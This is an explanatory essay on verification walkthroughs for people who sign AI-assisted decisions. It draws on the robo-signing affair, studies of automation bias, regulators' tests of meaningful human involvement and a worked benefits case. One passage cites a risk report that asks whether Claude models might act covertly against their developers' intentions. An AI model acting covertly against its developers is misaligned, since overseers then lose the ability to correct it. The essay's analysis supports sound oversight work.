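# Verification walkthroughs: making sure reviewers understand the AI-assisted decisions they sign

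## What a reviewer's signature claims, and why it can be empty

Organizations use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to recommend decisions that seriously affect people, such as a diagnosis, the refusal of a welfare benefit or the rejection of a job application. Laws and internal policies often require a person to review the recommendation and sign before it takes effect. By signing, the reviewer attests, by name and on the record, that they have checked the decision and that it is sound.

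The term "verification walkthrough" has no standard definition. Here it means a guided review in which the reviewer traces a decision claim by claim back to its evidence, explains it, and only then signs or refuses. It is meant to ensure that whoever signs has checked and understood the decision. People were signing for checks they had not made before AI, and still do, particularly when they have a lot to review and the paperwork comes from a source they trust. A well-documented example is the American "robo-signing" affair of 2010, in which employees of mortgage companies swore to personal knowledge of files they had not read.

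### The robo-signing affair

In 23 US states, a lender generally has to go to court to foreclose, which means seizing and selling the home of a borrower who has stopped paying. Judges there routinely decide these cases by summary judgment, from written filings and without a trial. The decision then depends largely on an affidavit, a statement sworn before a notary. In it, an employee of the servicer, the company that collects the payments, swears that they have personally reviewed the borrower's account and know how much the borrower owes.

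Lawyers for homeowners began to question these employees under oath. In September 2010 one servicer, GMAC Mortgage, suspended evictions in the 23 states while it reviewed its signing procedure, and JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and PNC soon halted foreclosure sales there too, according to Carpenter's (2010) briefing for the US Congress, *"Robo-Signing" and Other Alleged Documentation Problems*. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) Office of Inspector General then examined the five largest servicers of government-insured mortgages. Its report, *A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews* (2012), defines robo-signing as automatic signing without "a due diligence review or verification of the facts."

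Jeffrey Stephan, a team leader at GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed 400 affidavits a day and up to 10,000 a month, according to the same summary. Citigroup employees signed 60 to 200 documents a day, according to American Banker's *Government Reports Detail Pressure on Foreclosure Workers*. At Wells Fargo, a number of signers admitted to signing as many as 600 a day, according to the HUD Office of Inspector General's *Wells Fargo Bank Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012).

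In the Maine District Court's *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), Stephan described his routine step by step to Thomas Cox, the lawyer for a homeowner named Nicolle Bradbury. Outside law firms drafted the affidavits and filled in the figures. Stephan's staff printed them, stamped his name on them and brought them to his cubicle in folders. He compared the principal, interest, late charges and escrow with a company database, looked at the borrower's name, and signed. He insisted that he checked the figures every time. He did not read the other paragraphs, inspect the exhibits or check that they were all there, although he was swearing that the exhibits were true copies. When Cox asked, Stephan agreed that he did not know whether any part of an affidavit was true apart from the balances and the due date.

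He put the time at five to ten minutes per affidavit. Not everything he signed was an affidavit of this kind, but 400 documents at five minutes each would take more than 33 hours.

In *Federal National Mortgage Ass'n v. Bradbury* (2011), the Supreme Judicial Court of Maine called the affidavit in the case "a disturbing example of a reprehensible practice." The court upheld an order that Fannie Mae, the mortgage company that had brought the case, pay $23,779.36 of Bradbury's legal costs, but let stand the trial judge's refusal to pursue contempt of court. In February 2012, the Department of Justice and 49 state attorneys general announced a $25 billion settlement with five mortgage servicers.

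### Four claims in one signature

A person who signs under the words "I have reviewed this" makes at least four claims: that they saw the evidence, understood the reasoning, could have refused, and judge the decision right. Any of these can be false even when the signature is valid, meaning that an authorized person wrote it.

The mortgage crisis also produced signatures that were not valid even in that sense. An executive of Lender Processing Services, a Florida company, pleaded guilty to a scheme that put more than a million documents with forged signatures and false notarizations into public registries, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Executive at Florida-Based Lender Processing Services Inc. Admits Role*. Investigators can expose a forgery by finding out who signed. That check would not have caught Stephan, because he signed his own name and GMAC had appointed him a "limited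 signing officer" for the purpose. Justice Levy, who dissented in the Bradbury case because he wanted a hearing on contempt, pointed out that a careless signer can easily produce an affidavit that looks trustworthy on its face. Cox had to ask questions to find out how Stephan's was produced.

**I saw the evidence.** Most of the Wells Fargo signers checked only that their own name was correctly typed. Stephan saw more, but only on a screen, and he did not know how payment data got into the database or how GMAC kept it accurate. HUD's inspectors raised the same worry about Wells Fargo's reformed procedures, because signers were comparing the affidavit with a screen of compiled figures when they should have gone to the underlying books and records. A benefits officer who reads only an AI-written summary of a claimant's file is in much the same position, because the officer cannot tell from the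 summary whether it is accurate.

**I understood the reasoning.** Stephan received three days of training to head the signing team, with no written material. He had no training in summary judgment and told Cox that he did not know how courts used these affidavits, though he knew that a judge relied on them. Wells Fargo gave signers the title "vice president of loan documentation." One had previously worked at a pizza restaurant and a bank counter, another on a factory production line, and most told the inspectors that nothing in their education or work had prepared them for the task. Someone with so little preparation could read the whole file and still be unable to explain why the figures justified taking the house.

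A reviewer's signature claims that the reviewer could have refused to sign. The Wells Fargo evidence is strongest on this point. Signers told senior managers that they could not handle the workload, and several employees objected to swearing to knowledge they did not have. In March 2008, management responded by cutting the processing time from 5–7 days to 24–48 hours. Documents arrived at 9 a.m. and had to be ready by noon, and an email encouraged signers to set aside 30 minutes a day for signing. They often signed more than 100 affidavits in a morning. Signing 100 in 30 minutes would leave 18 seconds for each.

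One mid-level manager at the bank planned to have her staff read and verify every affidavit before signing it for two weeks, to show how many people the job needed. The backlog grew so fast that senior managers noticed within days and told her to go back to signing without reading. Nobody had forbidden staff to refuse to sign a particular affidavit, but the schedule left no time for it.

**I judge the decision right.** The servicers' defense rested on this claim. In a statement that National Mortgage Professional printed in *GMAC Apologizes for Actions of Robo-Signer*, GMAC maintained that the contents of its affidavits were factually accurate and that the faults lay in the notarization and the oath of personal knowledge. In November 2010, Carpenter said that nobody yet knew whether the bad paperwork hid wrongful foreclosures.

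Some of it did hide errors. In a footnote to his dissent, Levy noted that the affidavit against Bradbury left out an agreement that had modified her loan. The papers also indicated that GMAC had transferred the mortgage to Fannie Mae a month before agreeing to that modification. If so, GMAC no longer held the mortgage when it agreed. HUD's inspectors asked Chase to support the debts in 36 affidavits; Chase could produce documents for four, and three of those four were inaccurate. Among seven Bank of America affidavits, the inspectors found errors in the daily interest of between $16 and $470. These samples are far too small to give an error rate for the industry, but they show that the contents of the affidavits were not reliably accurate.

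Even if GMAC had been right that nearly every borrower had defaulted, Stephan's signature would have been empty, because he would have signed the wrong cases too. A reflexive attestation is a signature that someone gives without a check that could have led them to refuse. The odds that a signed decision is right equal the odds before review times the chance that the reviewer signs a right decision, divided by the chance that the reviewer signs a wrong one. If 95 of every 100 recommendations are right and the reviewer signs all 100, the two chances are equal, so a signed decision is still 95% likely to be right. If the reviewer instead signs the 95 and refuses three of the five wrong ones, the figure rises to about 98%.

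### Automation bias

The mortgage signers barely looked at what they signed. It is harder to judge a reviewer who does look, has the training and freedom to disagree, and still repeats the machine's answer. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of searching for evidence oneself.

It leads to two kinds of mistake. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI models that check software for security flaws, gives the usual definitions. People make a commission error when they follow wrong advice, and an omission error when they miss a problem because the aid did not flag it. A caseworker who refuses a valid claim because the system marked it as fraudulent makes a commission error, and a doctor who overlooks a fracture that the software left unmarked makes an omission error. People can also make the opposite mistake and ignore an aid that is usually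 right. Researchers call this disuse and often attribute it to false alarms.

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experimental literature in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found both kinds of error among novices and experts, in teams as well as individuals, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent these errors. They attributed much of the problem to attention, because people watch an automated task less closely when other tasks compete for their attention.

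Dratsch and colleagues measured the commission error among radiologists in 2023, in an experiment that Sánchez (2026) appraises in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each one a BI-RADS category, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. With each image they saw a category that they believed a new AI product had suggested. The suggestions were all correct for the first 10 images, to build the radiologists' trust, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

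| Readers | Rated correctly when the advice was right | Rated correctly when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Each of these readers could truthfully have signed that they had seen the evidence. They had the image in front of them and were free to disagree with the advice. Yet when the advice was wrong, even the most experienced group got more than half of the images wrong.

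The percentages do not carry over to a working clinic because the study was a simulation. No AI product generated the suggestions, their error rate of 12 in 40 is far worse than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The table also compares bad advice with good advice, so some of each gap may come from the good advice helping readers. The experiment does establish that wrong advice can make qualified readers at every level of experience perform worse.

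It is less clear how much experience protects a reader. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, once with AI markings and once without. Where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of the scans as unremarkable without the markings and 23.3% with them. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both times. Comparing readings with and without AI is a better test than comparing correct AI advice with incorrect advice, but each percentage is based on only 30 readings, and it would be rash to assume that senior reviewers are immune.

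Omission errors are easier to overlook, since a missing alert leaves nothing on the screen to disagree with. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking experiment with ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service. The readers detected a median of 71% of the cancers the AI had missed when they worked alone, but only 39% when they worked with the AI. The test set was small and deliberately full of errors. The result still matters for any review in which people look mainly at flagged cases, because a reviewer may sign off on an unflagged case only because the AI didn't flag it.

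The same thing happens when people rely on other people. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was labeled as coming from an AI system or a human expert. Stephan, who worked without any AI, told Cox that he relied on the outside lawyers to get the documents right.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), guided by more than 100 experts, concludes that automation bias persists and that evidence for it in work with generative AI has accumulated since January 2025. It cites a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favorably. The size of the effect varies with the task, the interface and how accountable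 people are for the result. An organization can change all three, which gives some reason for optimism. The finding about effort is especially relevant to review software that lets people accept with one click but asks for a written reason when they disagree.

Reviewers also can't find some faults by checking one case at a time. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers tested it across 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor who sees alerts one patient at a time has little chance of noticing either problem. Even a careful reviewer who signs for one decision can vouch only for that decision, not for the system that recommended it.

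### Where the walkthrough comes from

The verification walkthrough draws on two earlier practices, the older of which is the auditor's walkthrough. An auditor checks whether a company's controls work as its managers describe by picking a single transaction, such as a sale, and following it from the first order to the entry in the accounts, through every system and person that handles it. The auditor uses the same documents and screens as the staff and asks them at each stage what they do and what they would do if something looked wrong. HUD's inspectors wanted a similar walkthrough at the mortgage servicers, and HuffPost quoted their complaint that one bank "would not permit an effective walk through" of its signing process. The second practice is the structured walkthrough of program code, which spread among software teams in the 1970s. A programmer leads a few colleagues through a piece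 of code, line by line or with a sample input, and explains what each part does while they look for mistakes. The group writes the mistakes down and leaves the repairs for later. In a verification walkthrough, the reviewer traces one case back to its source documents, as an auditor would, and explains it, as a programmer would, before signing and in front of someone who can object.

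## Procedural review and substantive review

An auditor who follows one sale through a company's books wants to know whether the staff followed the company's rules and whether the figure in the accounts is right. Auditors test these separately because staff can follow every rule and still record a wrong figure, or ignore the rules and record a correct one. The same distinction applies to AI-assisted decisions. In a procedural review, someone checks that the people involved carried out the required steps and recorded them. In a substantive review, someone checks that the decision is right, given the evidence and the rule that applies.

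### What each kind of review can detect

Auditors call the two kinds of test "tests of controls" and "substantive procedures." International Standard on Auditing 330, *The Auditor's Responses to Assessed Risks*, which auditors in many countries follow, defines them by their purpose. Auditors use tests of controls to evaluate how well a company's safeguards prevent serious errors in the accounts, or find and correct them, and substantive procedures to look for the errors themselves.

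Suppose a company requires a manager to approve every invoice above $10,000, and the auditor picks one for $12,000. To test the control, the auditor checks that a manager with the authority to approve the invoice did so before it was paid. To test the substance, the auditor compares the invoice with the contract, the delivery note and the bank statement, and may write to the supplier. Each test can reveal a problem that the other cannot, because a properly approved invoice may be for goods that never arrived, and a correct invoice may never have been approved.

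In a benefits office, a procedural reviewer can find that a caseworker never opened the claimant's file, that the refusal letter left out the right to appeal, or that the office was running outdated software. But if the caseworker opened every document and completed every field, the reviewer will not find that the software counted a one-time payment as monthly income, because finding that error requires reading the bank statement.

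GMAC relied on this distinction when it defended its figures but not its signing procedure. The argument is coherent, but the procedure had been the court's main reason for trusting the figures. Once it failed, somebody had to check the figures directly.

### Verification and judgment

A substantive reviewer needs something to check the decision against, and sometimes the file contains no single right answer. In a November 2026 conference paper, *Distinguishing Verification from Judgment in Human-in-the-Loop Evidence Synthesis*, Frederickson distinguishes two parts of reviewing AI output. Reviewers do verification when they check whether the output matches a target someone has already specified, and they use judgment when they choose the target or decide which kind of error matters more. Frederickson's examples come from evidence synthesis, which combines the results of many medical studies.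 Confirming that the AI copied a number correctly from a study is verification, while deciding whether to keep a borderline study is judgment, because the answer depends on whether missing a relevant study would harm the review more than including an irrelevant one.

The paper is a conceptual analysis with no experiment, but simple arithmetic supports its main point. Suppose a reviewer thinks a benefit claim has probability *p* of being fraudulent. Refusing a valid claim does harm *a*, and paying a fraudulent one does harm *b*. The expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *a* for refusing and *p* × *b* for paying, so refusing is less harmful only when *p* is greater than *a* / (*a* + *b*).

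If wrongly refusing a family its income and wrongly paying are equally bad, the reviewer should refuse whenever fraud is more likely than not. If wrongly refusing is four times as bad, the reviewer should refuse only when the probability of fraud is above 80%. Two reviewers who both put the probability at 70% could therefore reach opposite decisions without either having misread anything. A third reviewer would give the office a majority but no rule for weighing the two harms. Frederickson argues that adding a person does not resolve such a case unless the organization makes the decision rule and the tradeoff explicit.

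This also limits what agreement between people and an AI system can prove. If they disagree about what a payslip shows, at least one of them is wrong, but they may disagree about a borderline refusal only because they weigh the harms differently.

Most decisions involve both procedural and substantive review. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, gives an example from hiring. An algorithm can easily check whether an applicant has the required years of work experience, but judging the quality of the writing in a cover letter generally requires a human reader. The draft also describes an interviewer who thinks a candidate lacks leadership qualities, then learns that an algorithm has scored the candidate's leadership at 9 based on the cover letter. Because the score looks so precise, the interviewer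 may begin to doubt an impression that is hard to put into words. Reviewers may therefore find it hardest to disagree with an algorithm on questions of judgment, where they have no document to point to.

"Verification" has a narrower meaning in Frederickson's paper than in the term "verification walkthrough." A reviewer doing a walkthrough has to verify the facts and make the judgment, and it helps to know which one a given step requires.

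### The British test

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organization that puts a person into the process can argue that the article does not apply, which gives it an incentive to add a reviewer who does very little. Regulators have therefore had to work out how much a reviewer must do before a decision no longer counts as solely automated.

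Research on this has been of limited help. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies of accountability for applications built on large language models and found that researchers often invoke human oversight without stating who reviews, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule the system.

The United Kingdom has kept its own version of the GDPR since leaving the EU, and Parliament amended it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new wording, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. On March 31, 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the country's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on what that means. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person involved should:

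- assess and review the decision at a point where doing so can actually affect the outcome;
- have the ability to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors on which the decision was based.

An inspector could confirm much of this from paperwork. Job descriptions show who has authority, and training records show who attended a course. Paperwork is much weaker evidence of whether the reviewer really assessed the decision and took the relevant data into account in a particular case.

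The ICO expects reviewers to apply the criteria every time they make a decision about a person. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no meaningful human involvement. Auditors routinely work from samples, which can support an opinion on the accounts as a whole. But a reviewer signs a decision about one applicant, and carefully reviewing someone else's file does not help that applicant.

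The reviewer also has to be involved before the organization applies the decision, while they can still change it. People who design the system do not count as reviewers, since they finish their work long before the system produces a decision about anyone. A clerk who only enters the data does not count either. The ICO wants organizations to record how the reviewer was involved.

The five criteria are best read as minimum conditions for a substantive review. They do not require the reviewer to be right, or even good at finding mistakes. The radiologists who repeated wrong ratings in the mammogram experiment could plausibly have met all five. An organization that meets the criteria still has to find out whether its reviewers catch errors.

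By early December 2026, the ICO had not published the final version of its guidance on automated decisions. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on May 29, and its *Technology* page lists the final version as due in winter 2026. *AdTech 3.0* (2026), the regulator's November 13 report on online advertising, still described the guidance as forthcoming. The ICO must also prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which courts will have to take into account in relevant cases. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, that code is not expected to take effect until 2027.

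### Recruiters and "red" candidates

On the same day as the draft, the ICO published what it had learned from employers who use automated tools to select job applicants. More than 30 employers took part voluntarily, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* (2026). Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the conversations ran from March 2025 to January 2026, and that the ICO concluded many of the employers were probably making solely automated decisions.

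Most of the employers disagreed. They told the ICO that their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores on a dashboard and selected candidates for the next stage by hand. The ICO explains in *Meaningful human involvement* that it was not persuaded because it frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. The tools directed managers' attention to some candidates and away from others, and the employers could not consistently show how they prevented this when they received many applications.

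An ICO case study describes an employer whose tool marks each candidate red, amber or green. The hiring manager can open every candidate's answers and was told in training to review all the scores. In practice, the manager concentrates on the green candidates, reviews some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated decisions, even though a person clicked to reject the candidates.

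This employer would do well in a procedural review that looked only at records. It has a written instruction, a trained manager, access to the evidence and a human click for every rejection. But it lacks a check that could have moved a red candidate into the next round. Its effort is also misplaced, because a person weighs the answers of successful candidates while rejected candidates get hardly any attention.

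By contrast, the ICO describes a recruiter who reviews every candidate's score, profile and answers, consults other material such as CVs, and then decides whether each person progresses. This counts as meaningful involvement. An employer that does not want to pay for that much review can lawfully automate the rejections, subject to the Act's restrictions, but it must provide safeguards, including telling candidates about the decision and letting them contest it and obtain human intervention.

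The study does not show how common the problem is, because employers who volunteer to talk to a regulator are not a representative sample, and the ICO describes the pattern as frequent without giving a rate. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel professionals reported automating rejections entirely. That figure covers openly automated rejections, not managers who glance at a decision and click to confirm it. Click records will not identify those managers, which helps explain why the ICO has suggested giving reviewers deliberately misleading cases.

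### Tests elsewhere in Europe and in California

The Dutch data protection authority published its final guidance on human intervention on July 23, 2025. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) presents the guidance as practical help for organizations that want human intervention to be more than symbolic. The guidance covers people, technology and design, process, and governance. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), it addresses workloads and the authority to override the system, and calls for organizations to monitor how often reviewers override it.

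The Dutch and British approaches differ most in the information they expect a reviewer to use. The ICO's fifth criterion refers to the data and factors "on which the decision was based." The Dutch guidance requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including ones the algorithm did not have. Both regulators use the example of an employee who clocks in late. In the British version, a clocking-in system flags repeated lateness, a personnel manager reviews that data and decides to issue a warning, and the ICO counts this as meaningful involvement. In the Dutch consultation draft, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in later than colleagues, and the reviewer notices that the worker had a dentist's appointment that day.

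A manager who looked only at the clocking-in data could verify that the worker was late but not find out why. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens draft gives similar cases. An algorithm may treat an unusually large amount as a sign of fraud when someone has misplaced a comma, or draw the wrong conclusion from an empty address field when the person's address is protected. The draft also notes that more information is not always better, because reviewers bring their own biases to it and asking people for further details can burden them. Even so, the Dutch standard is the better one for a substantive review, since a reviewer who has only the system's input data has little chance of noticing what is missing from it.

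The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, distinguishes meaningful oversight from effective oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (September 2025). Oversight is meaningful when a person is actively involved, not just as a formality, and is in a position to improve decisions. It is effective when it tangibly improves outcomes, for example by preventing harm or making decisions fairer. The two definitions overlap, but the second gives an organization something to measure. A manager could read every application carefully and still let through as many wrong rejections as before.

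The EDPS also rejects the assumption that a decision is no longer automated once a person supervises it. Its example is a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision about custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool. Where reviewers rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS proposes a "presumption of automation by default," meaning that the organization should treat the system as if it operated on its own and design the oversight accordingly. The EDPS states that its paper offers no legal interpretation, but the EU's Court of Justice had moved in a similar direction in December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. The court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan.

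Regulators can impose large penalties under these rules, but the biggest recent one mainly concerned whether anyone had reviewed the decisions at all. In August 2026, the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automatic deactivations of drivers' accounts. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement from CNIL, the French regulator that had received the original complaint, cites a complete absence of human intervention. Uber disputes the facts and announced an appeal. It told Reuters that its policies include human review and that it had never automated permanent deactivations (*Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). The case gives little guidance on employers like the one with the red candidates, where someone did click.

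Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. A separate article requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

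National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* reads the Act as requiring oversight that is "substantive rather than merely procedural." That reasonably describes the Act's aim, but Article 14 mostly concerns what a reviewer must be able to do. A provider could give a clear explanation and a working override button to a hiring manager who never uses either. The article comes closest to requiring a substantive check of each case when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police, migration and border authorities.

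Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for many high-risk systems on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on July 27 postponed it. The new date for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment and credit assessment, is December 2, 2027, according to National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, it is August 2, 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). The GDPR's rules on automated decisions continue to apply.

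California's privacy regulations cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, employment and health care. To keep its technology out of this category, a business must have a human reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyzes it along with any other information relevant to the decision, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. Businesses that already use covered technology for significant decisions have until January 1, 2027, to comply.

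California's reference to other relevant information puts it closer to the Dutch guidance than to the British draft. A recruiter who reads only the software's score does not meet the definition, however well the recruiter understands the score. Someone still has to examine what the reviewer did, though, because a business in California, as in Europe, can avoid the rules on automated technology by claiming that a person was involved in the decision.

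### What a procedure can achieve

The history of the surgical safety checklist suggests that procedural review is more than a formality. The World Health Organization's checklist has 19 items, which the operating team goes through aloud at three points: before anesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. The team uses it to confirm the patient's identity and the site of the operation, check that any antibiotics needed were given on time, and count the sponges and instruments, but not to reconsider whether the patient should have the operation.

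*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared outcomes for patients treated before and after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced a checklist. Ontario later required hospitals to report publicly on their use of checklists, and nearly all of them adopted one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after it at 101 hospitals.

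| | Before the checklist | After the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| **Eight hospitals (2009)** | 3,733 patients | 3,955 patients |
| Deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Complications | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| **Ontario (2014)** | 109,341 operations | 106,370 operations |
| Deaths (adjusted) | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications (adjusted) | 3.86% | 3.82% |

The death rate in the eight hospitals fell by almost half. The small fall in Ontario was not statistically significant. Urbach and colleagues' results are compatible with anything from a reduction of about 20% in the odds of death to an increase of 3%. The checklist may still have helped there, but the results rule out a benefit on the scale of the earlier study, at least in the first three months.

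In *The Checklist Conundrum*, an editorial published with the Ontario study, the physician and patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape wrote that the checklist probably failed because teams had not actually used it, whatever the hospitals reported. Ticking the boxes is easy, but getting a surgical team to stop and talk takes time and local effort. Urbach and colleagues themselves thought that more intensive team training or better monitoring might have produced a larger effect.

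There is direct evidence, though from a different hospital, that checklist records can be badly wrong. Levy and colleagues watched 142 operations on children for *Implementing a surgical checklist* (2012). The hospital's own data showed 100% compliance with the pre-incision part of the checklist, but the observers saw no team complete all 13 items, and teams completed four on average.

The Ontario hospitals may be less to blame for the difference in results. Before the checklist arrived, their patients were already about half as likely to die as those in the 2009 study, which left less room for improvement. The 2009 study also had no control group, so some of its fall in deaths may have come from other changes at the hospitals or from staff taking more care because researchers were watching. We cannot tell from the two studies how much each of these contributed.

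Leape's explanation matters most to anyone designing a review, because it would mean that Ontario required a record of the check but staff did not reliably do the check. A sponge count can prevent a serious injury, but if a nurse ticks the box without counting, the hospital has the same record and none of the protection. Similarly, a reviewer can fill in a field labeled "I have reviewed the applicant's answers" without reviewing them.

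### Why a high-stakes decision needs both

Procedural reviewers miss wrong decisions made by people who followed all the steps. If a lender's software confuses two people with the same name, a reviewer may open the file, complete the form and send the correct letter to the wrong person. Procedural reviewers also don't notice when people record steps they did not perform, unless the reviewers watch the work or look for evidence beyond the record.

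Substantive reviewers can miss procedural failures. A caseworker who rereads a refusal and finds it correct may not notice that the office never gave the claimant a chance to respond, or that the letter omitted the appeal deadline. Either failure wrongs the claimant even if the refusal was right. The caseworker also can't tell from carefully checking one file whether colleagues opened the other 999. A substantive check also depends on a complete file, so a procedural check is needed to confirm that the file includes the claimant's latest documents.

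Auditors have long had to decide how far one kind of test can replace the other. Under International Standard on Auditing 330, an auditor must carry out substantive procedures on every material part of the accounts, however low the assessed risk. The standard requires this partly because auditors may misjudge the risk and managers can override controls. It also requires tests of controls when substantive procedures alone cannot provide enough evidence. That can happen when a company processes transactions entirely by computer and keeps no other record of them. The auditor then has to establish that the system's records are reliable before checking anything against them.

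For low-stakes decisions, an organization might reasonably rely on good procedures and recheck a sample. That is harder to defend when a mistake could deprive someone of a home, a job or medical treatment, because the person affected bears all the harm from an error that the sample missed. The extra work need not double the time. The auditing standard allows a "dual-purpose test," in which the auditor examines one invoice both for the manager's approval and for the correctness of the amount. A hiring manager could handle a red candidate similarly, by opening the answers, comparing them with the requirements of the job, and recording which answer justifies the rejection. A colleague could then see from the record that the manager had opened the file, and could read the cited answer to check whether it justifies the rejection.

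## The walkthrough, step by step

The following case is invented. A benefits office pays a monthly benefit to people with low earnings and stops it when a claimant earns more than £1,000 a month. Many employers do not pay monthly, so the office converts pay to a monthly figure by dividing it by the number of weeks it covers, multiplying by 52 and dividing by 12. An AI system reads one claimant's file and recommends stopping the benefit because monthly earnings of £1,240 exceed the £1,000 limit. It attaches the payslip, quotes the limit and drafts a letter to the claimant.

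The payslip does show pay of £1,240, but for the six weeks from June 1 to July 12. Under the conversion rule, the claimant's monthly earnings are:

£1,240 ÷ 6 × 52 ÷ 12 ≈ £896

The claimant is £104 under the limit and should keep the benefit.

Suppose the office gives its reviewers a form with three checkboxes: payslip attached, limit quoted, letter drafted. A reviewer can honestly tick all three and sign. A fourth box for "amount matches payslip" would not catch the mistake, because £1,240 appears in both places. Once the office discovers the mistake, it should add a box for the pay period, since a checklist is an easy way to catch errors that staff already know about. But the new box won't catch the next unfamiliar error, such as a payslip that includes a refund of travel expenses.

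In a walkthrough, the reviewer works out what to check from the decision itself. There are six steps.

| Step | What the reviewer starts with | What the reviewer records |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List the claims | The recommendation and the rule that applies | Everything that must be true for the decision to be right |
| 2. Rank them | The list of claims | How large a mistake in each claim would reverse the decision |
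| 3. Trace them to their sources | The claims that could reverse the decision, and the original documents | The document, the place in it and what it shows |
| 4. Look for defeating evidence | The traced claims and any other records within reach | Where the reviewer looked and what turned up |
| 5. Explain the decision back | The reviewer's own notes, with the AI's summary closed | A short explanation and what would change the decision |
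| 6. Sign, refuse or escalate | The record so far | The outcome, the reason and what nobody checked |

A reviewer who comes across a new claim partway through adds it to the list and takes it through the same steps.

### 1. List the claims

The AI gave one reason for stopping the benefit, but it contains five claims that all have to be true. The first four are that the payslip belongs to the claimant, the pay is £1,240, the limit is £1,000, and the rule requires the office to stop the benefit as soon as earnings pass the limit. The fifth is that the claimant earned the £1,240 in one month, which the AI claimed only by using the word "monthly."

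Unstated claims like this are easy to miss. When a decision depends on a calculation, the reviewer can find them by writing out the formula and filling in each number. Here, the conversion rule requires a number of weeks, which the AI's explanation doesn't give. For a decision without a formula, the reviewer can ask which fact in the file satisfies each phrase of the rule.

This step fails when the reviewer copies the AI's reasons and treats them as the full list. An AI system can suggest claims that the reviewer has forgotten, but the reviewer should write their own list first. Otherwise, their list may have the same gaps as the AI's.

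Longer arguments can be broken down in the same way. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the dangers of the company's own AI models, called Claude. One section examines whether the models might cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. It divides the argument into eight numbered claims, some with sub-claims, followed by a list of limitations. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that the company's "threat modeling," its account of how things could go wrong, is sufficient. People often leave that kind of claim unstated, although a risk assessment can be right about every danger it considers and still miss the most important one.

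### 2. Rank the claims

Reviewers don't have time to investigate every claim equally, so they rank the claims by how wrong each would have to be to reverse the decision.

| Claim | Mistake that would reverse the decision |
|---|---|
| The payslip belongs to the claimant | It belongs to someone else |
| The pay is £1,240 | The true figure is £1,000 or less |
| The pay covers one month | It covers about 5.4 weeks or more |
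| The limit is £1,000 | The true limit is £1,240 or more |
| The benefit stops once earnings pass the limit | An exemption or a grace period applies |

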